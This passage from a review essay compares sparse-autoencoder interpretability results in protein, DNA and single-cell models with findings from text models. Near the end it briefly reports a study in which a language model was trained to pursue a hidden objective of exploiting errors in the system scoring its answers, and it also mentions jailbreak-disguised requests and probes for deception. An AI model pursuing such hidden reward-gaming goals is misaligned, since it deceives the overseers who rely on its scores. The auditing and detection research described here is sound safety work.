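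The score also slightly overstates the raw feature's performance, because the *LAMBDA* researchers smoothed the signal, merged nearby hits and discarded short or weak ones before scoring it, although they treated the other genomic models in much the same way. On the other hand, their list of true prophages is incomplete. They reviewed 305 unlisted regions that at least two models had flagged and judged 22 to be likely phages. Many of the rest looked like remnants or other mobile pieces of DNA, which resemble prophages. Perhaps f/19746 represents something like "mobile DNA" in general, and "prophage" is the nearest label biologists had.

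*LAMBDA* includes a random-weights control, though on whole activations rather than SAE features. Simple classifiers used these activations to tell phage DNA from bacterial DNA in short segments. With Nucleotide Transformer v2, they reached an MCC of 0.951 when the model was trained and 0.583 when its weights were random. Since classifiers can partly separate the two kinds of DNA using a random network, a feature that separates them moderately well would need a similar comparison before anyone credited it to training.

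### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. The two best-known examples, Geneformer and scGPT, were each trained on at least 30 million cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. About 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features matched at least one entry in five biological databases.

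One of these databases, TRRUST, lists transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down) and the genes they control. Kendiukhov found between 133 and 164 matches with TRRUST in each of Geneformer's first five layers. These matches suggest that the model represents gene regulation, but a model that had learned only which genes are active together would produce such matches too, because genes under the same control tend to be active together.

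Kendiukhov tested the features on cells in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time. If a feature represents what a transcription factor controls, it should change when that factor is turned down. The experiment covered 100 genes, with 20 cells for each, and at least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors listed in TRRUST, and the changed features corresponded to the factor's known targets for only three of these (6%).

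The SAE had been trained on a single leukemia cell line, which might have limited it. Kendiukhov therefore trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. It succeeded for five of the 48, but none of the original three was among them, so even these few successes may be luck.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the SAE. The evidence supports this but doesn't settle it, because TRRUST records only a fraction of real regulatory links and, with two or three changed features per gene, each factor had few chances to pass. A useful baseline would be how often the known targets shift detectably in the raw measurements of the same 20 cells, since no feature could be expected to do better. Kendiukhov ran the test only on Geneformer, so the result doesn't show whether scGPT has the same limit. Still, this is the clearest case so far of labels suggesting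 more than an experiment could confirm, with more than a hundred label matches per layer but only three successes.

### Changing a feature

All of these tests observe features without touching them. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change its activation and let the rest of the network run. In the usual form of steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's internal state h:

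h ← h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens or reverses it.

Simon and Zou ran a small intervention of this kind on ESM2. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three of their features are active on glycines in such repeats. They strengthened these features on one glycine and hid the residue three places further on. ESM2 then gave a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position. When they instead strengthened features for glycine in general, only the position they had changed was affected. So the two kinds of feature, which both activate on glycine, have different effects, and the effects fit their descriptions. They chose a simple example because, for most biological concepts, it is hard to say what a successful change should look like in the sequence.

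ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from ESM2's activations, which allows more ambitious tests. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan and colleagues found a feature in the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM2 that tracks how water-repellent a residue is. They weakened it while ESMFold processed myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein of muscle. ESMFold still received the correct sequence, but the surface exposed to water in its prediction grew by 31.5%, from about 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms. An increase is expected because water-repellent residues tend to sit inside a protein.

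The larger surface is a wrong prediction, because the real myoglobin had not changed. The experiment shows that ESMFold relies on this direction when it predicts how exposed a protein is, but only for one protein and in a version of ESMFold that received just the last layer of ESM2 instead of all its layers. The controls gave mixed results. Steering four randomly chosen features had little or no effect. Strengthening the water-repellence feature should have shrunk the surface, but the surface hardly changed at moderate strengths and grew by 16% at the highest. The results for both controls also include changes in the protein's sequence, so they appear to come from runs where the sequence was free to change, and they support the fixed-sequence result only indirectly. The researchers add that a simple linear probe might have achieved the same effect.

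Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer uses its features by switching off each of 50 well-labeled features and comparing the change in the model's output at genes that fit the feature's label with the change at other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and for six features it was above 10. This shows that the features affect the output, but the method partly inflates the ratio, because the labels came from the genes on which each feature was most active, and switching a feature off matters most where it was active. The same test on scGPT gave a median of 0.98, which indicates no specificity. Kendiukhov attributes this to using placeholder values for gene activity in that run.

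### Steering for protein design

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) put this idea to practical use by steering a model towards better proteins. They studied the common situation where a laboratory has tested only a few variants. For each of six existing datasets, covering five proteins, they used 24 tested variants to find the SAE features that best predicted performance, then strengthened those features to propose new variants. Their abstract reports that steering produced the top variants "in 83% of cases", compared with designing with ESM2 alone.

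The 83% means five datasets out of six. In five of the six datasets, nobody had measured the new variants, so a neural network trained on the existing data estimated how good they were. The sixth dataset contains real measurements for every possible variant at four positions. There the best steered variant scored 3.89, the best of a set of random variants scored 3.61, and the best from either ESM2 method scored 1.69. Steering had a better average than random choice (0.67 against 0.33), so it helped, but much of its lead over ESM2 on this dataset reflects how badly the ESM2 methods did.

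A more basic limit for interpretability is that Tsui and colleagues chose features by how well they predicted performance, regardless of what the features might represent, so the method could work equally well even if every biological name for those features were wrong.

Goodfire says that Evo 2, a DNA model, is much harder to steer than a text model. Some of the reasons probably apply to other biological models too. In a text model, researchers can hold a feature at a high value throughout a passage, and anyone can read the result and see whether the topic or tone has changed. Simon and Zou point out that protein features rarely stay active over a whole stretch of sequence, so it isn't obvious where to apply the change. And nobody can tell by reading a stretch of DNA whether it does what the researcher intended. Poor steering is therefore weak evidence against a feature, because the problem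 may be how researchers apply the change or judge the result.

### Following a computation from layer to layer

Steering one feature shows that it matters but not how the model computed it. Berger included transcoders in her group's study because they might reveal a model's logic, which requires connecting features across layers. This is difficult when each layer has its own dictionary. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that only 2–3% of the features in one layer had a close match in the next, so a concept that persists through the network may be represented by a different feature in each layer.

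Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, address this with a method called ProtoMech, which they applied to ESM2. A cross-layer transcoder learns the features of all layers together. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of every later layer, so the prediction for layer l is a sum over the layers up to it:

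ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗzₖ, for k ≤ l

Here zₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and Dₖₗ holds what those features add at layer l. A concept that forms early no longer needs a new feature at each step, which should make the chains shorter and easier to follow.

ProtoMech kept 82–89% of ESM2's performance on classifying proteins into families and predicting their function, so its features carry most of what ESM2 needs for these tasks. This result would be less impressive if a much cruder method did nearly as well, which it could, since family membership is often easy to recognise from a few conserved residues. The missing 11–18% may also matter more than its size suggests if it comes from the difficult proteins, where an explanation would be most useful. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends the approach to ProGen3, a model that generates new proteins.

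A study of ESMFold goes further in checking the links. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, examined the folding trunk, the 48 blocks that turn ESM2's activations into a structure. They trained SAEs at five depths. To measure how much an earlier feature i contributes to a later feature j, they scaled all the earlier features up from zero to their real values and added up the effect of feature i along the way:

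Eᵢⱼ = zᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂zⱼ(αz)/∂zᵢ) dα

For a given feature j, these contributions add up to the total change in that feature between the zero point and the real input. However, they are calculated from gradients, and the network never encounters the zero point in normal use. Liu and colleagues therefore also intervened in the running model and report that this confirmed the links.

They also found that ESM2 supplies most of the information about single residues, while the trunk computes how residues relate in space. They showed this by adding the trunk's features to a probe on ESM2's last layer and measuring the gain in AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a true case above a false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The trunk's features raised the score by 0.318 for predicting which residues touch. Adding trunk features that had been shuffled across examples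 changed it by no more than about 0.01.

Berger's hope is thus partly met. Researchers can now trace which features influence which others across the layers of a protein model, and in ESMFold they have checked such links by intervention. But reading a chain of features as reasoning also requires the right name for every feature. If each name independently has an 80% chance of being right, all five names in a five-feature chain will be right only about a third of the time.

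## How the evidence from text models compares

Most of the protein studies test whether SAE features are readable. For text models, the debate is now about whether readable features are useful, and SAEs are usually compared with linear probes, which take much less compute to train.

### SAE features against linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model. They took harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, and disguised some of them. Some harmful requests came inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply. Some requests looked harmful but were harmless, for example because the user only wanted a word count of the text. The group trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used different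 jailbreaks and disguises.

Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse on new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They had reasoned that an ordinary probe can fit any pattern that happens to separate the training prompts, while a probe limited to a few readable features should detect the concept itself and so work better on new jailbreaks. A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open text model from Google, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

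Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. When a linear probe was trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations rather than on the activations themselves, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new kinds. The rest of the problem may be that Gemma doesn't represent harmful intent as one concept or a simple mix of a few, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. Or Gemma may represent the concept and the SAE learned it badly. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, and they gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

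Results on harmful intent might not hold for other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each question, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, much as Brixi and colleagues did for DNA, and trained a classifier on them.

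They then imitated a practitioner who has several tools and uses whichever does best on validation data. They ran this procedure once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, when one answer was rare, or when the researchers flipped some of the labels.

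SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test prompts were of a different kind from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. The feature was easy to interpret but narrower than the concept, like the InterPLM feature that activates on two residues of a long domain.

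An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAEs, which Kantamneni and colleagues suspect came partly from a weak baseline. On a subset of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt beat ordinary probes on the last token (a word or part of one) 19.6% of the time. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing every such disagreement to pooling across tokens, since the studies also differ in their classifiers and how they select features.

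Work from 2026 points to much the same conclusion. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a newer design on the same 113 datasets and improved only marginally on older SAEs. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), SAE features from Gemma 2 27B detected deception about as well as the raw activations, or slightly worse, in most settings. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also almost matched fully trained ones at probing (0.69 against 0.72). The gap between SAEs and linear probes also appears without the messy labels found in text. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features, and linear probes detected the most common of these features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88.

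### The same comparison in biology

An SAE adds no information to a model's activations, so its features can help a classifier only by being easier to use. This should matter most when there are few labeled examples.

In biology, as in text, SAE features mostly do not beat other methods. In *LAMBDA*, Evo 2's prophage feature came close to a supervised classifier but did not beat it, and Adams and colleagues' probes on ESM2 did about equally well with features or activations. The main exception comes from Tsui and colleagues, who trained probes on 8 to 384 tested protein variants to predict how well variants function. Probes on SAE features beat probes on ESM2's activations and outputs in 58% of the comparisons.

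Many of these wins are small. With 24 randomly chosen training variants of the human protein GRB2, predictions from SAE features had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the measurements, compared with 0.52 for predictions from ESM2's activations. Results varied by about 0.05 between runs. For green fluorescent protein, the gap was wider (0.38 against 0.26), but a probe on ESM2's outputs did better than both, at 0.43.

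Still, SAEs have done better with scarce data in proteins than in text. One possible reason is that Tsui and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each dataset on relatives of the protein being studied, so each dictionary could specialise in the variation that mattered. Smith and colleagues' gain from chat data is consistent with this. But the protein baselines may also have been too weak. Tsui and colleagues averaged activations over the whole protein, and a probe that learns which positions to weight more heavily could narrow the gap, as it did in text.

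### Are neurons really unreadable?

The case for SAEs assumes that a network's own neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and gave the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by the Goodfire researcher Cammarata, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread such examples. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the open text model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its two poles. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs,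 and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages are preliminary, and they depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single job. A neuron that looks mixed has often grown outwards from a single job. For example, one began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass of another Qwen model. The model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that someone interpreting the model can ignore most of the activations.

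*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, which explains activations that otherwise seem incoherent. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

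The question is still open. The same news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Explaining a prediction from a larger model would therefore mean reading more neurons, even if every neuron were clear. Readable neurons also have the same practical weakness as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels.

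These findings suggest that SAEs in the protein studies may have outperformed a weak baseline. However, the text and protein studies use "neuron" differently. Tigges and colleagues mean the hidden units inside a feed-forward block, while the 320 neurons in Simon and Zou's comparison are the numbers in the representation that one layer passes to the next. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which borrowed Simon and Zou's architecture, describes the SAE's input this way.

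There is a mathematical reason to expect hidden units to be easier to read. A block reads the representation x through a matrix W, as Wx. Suppose someone rotates the representation to Rx and replaces W with WR⁻¹. The block then receives

WR⁻¹Rx = Wx

which is exactly what it received before. If one adjusts the other weights to match, the network computes the same thing (normalisation steps complicate this a little), although every individual number in the representation has changed. Those numbers therefore have no special claim to a meaning of their own. Hidden units do have one, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, and a rotation at that point would change the result.

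The hidden units of ESM2 might therefore match many more concepts than Simon and Zou's neurons did, especially if researchers scored both the positive and negative values of each unit. The baseline in Gujral and colleagues' study may have the same weakness if it also used the representation's own values. A fair test would score ESM2's hidden units and SAE features against the same Swiss-Prot concepts, with the same shuffled-weights control.

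Until someone runs that test on a protein model, the text findings give us reason to doubt the protein studies but don't refute them. The test could go either way. In Cammarata's experiments on image models, smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the smallest ESM2 model is very small. If the hidden units matched as many concepts as the features, the matches would still show what ESM2 represents, but nobody would need an SAE to find them.

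### Where the right answers come from

Swiss-Prot's curators labeled zinc fingers independently of ESM2, so a feature that matches their label is supported by evidence from outside the model. Text has labels too, but many depend on somebody's judgement. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. On the disputed sentences, one SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels did.

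Deception is even harder to label because it depends on the model's internal state. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a role, and no catalogue records which. Researchers therefore build models for which they already know part of the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs in 2024 on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The moves determine the board, so the researchers could compute where every piece stood at any point and check how well SAE features matched those positions. Unlike Swiss-Prot's labels, these labels cover piece positions completely. Such a test can show whether an SAE recovers precise facts that a model needs for its task, and it allows a fair comparison between SAE designs. It cannot show that the same SAE would find a concept without a sharp definition. A feature for a strategy that nobody had labeled would also count as a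 failure.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, using SAEs among other tools. This kind of test checks the conclusion of a whole investigation, which is closer to what safety researchers need than a match with a label.

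Success at auditing provides little evidence about individual features, since a team can reach the right conclusion with a misnamed feature or by searching the training data. An objective that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Smith and colleagues nevertheless list auditing among the promising uses of SAEs. Shone and Dunlap have since found that neurons also help auditors uncover hidden behaviors, so success at auditing doesn't by itself favor SAEs.

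### Two readings of the biological results

The protein and DNA studies can be read as showing that the method does not depend on human language. This matters because someone who reads the passages that activate a text feature can find a theme in almost any of them. The risk is lower with protein features because the Swiss-Prot labels were made independently of the model and matched no features in the shuffled ESM2.

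The method did need some adjustment. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of the same design on text, image, protein and DNA models. For every text model they could avoid dead features, which never activate on any input. For many protein and image models, most of the dictionary stayed dead even with the best settings. The cause is that some numbers in these models' activations are large and nearly constant. With μ as the average activation, a feature with encoder weights w receives

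w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, so a large negative value keeps the feature off for all inputs and a large positive value keeps it always on. On AlphaFold3, subtracting μ beforehand reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. So the dead features came from the geometry of the activations and had little to do with biology.

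The other reading is that the methods did not have to transfer far from text models. ESM2 has the same kind of architecture as many text models and a similar training task. Evo 2 is also trained on a similar task, but its architecture differs more because it relies heavily on convolutions. Biological concepts are also unusually well defined. A zinc finger has a beginning and an end, and evolution has repeated it in thousands of proteins, whereas people disagree about what counts as harmful intent.

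Agreement with a catalogue also shows only that a feature recovers something biologists already knew. According to the discussion in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the probing results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features without labels. Matches with Swiss-Prot don't test discovery either, which weakens this defence of SAEs.

The first reading is right that readable features do not require readable data. The second is a better guide to concepts like deception, and some of its support comes from biology. Gene regulation varies with the type and state of a cell, and Geneformer's label matches there mostly failed Kendiukhov's experimental test. One could test the role of crispness directly by having biologists rate how sharply each Swiss-Prot concept is defined, then checking whether SAE features match the vaguer concepts less well.
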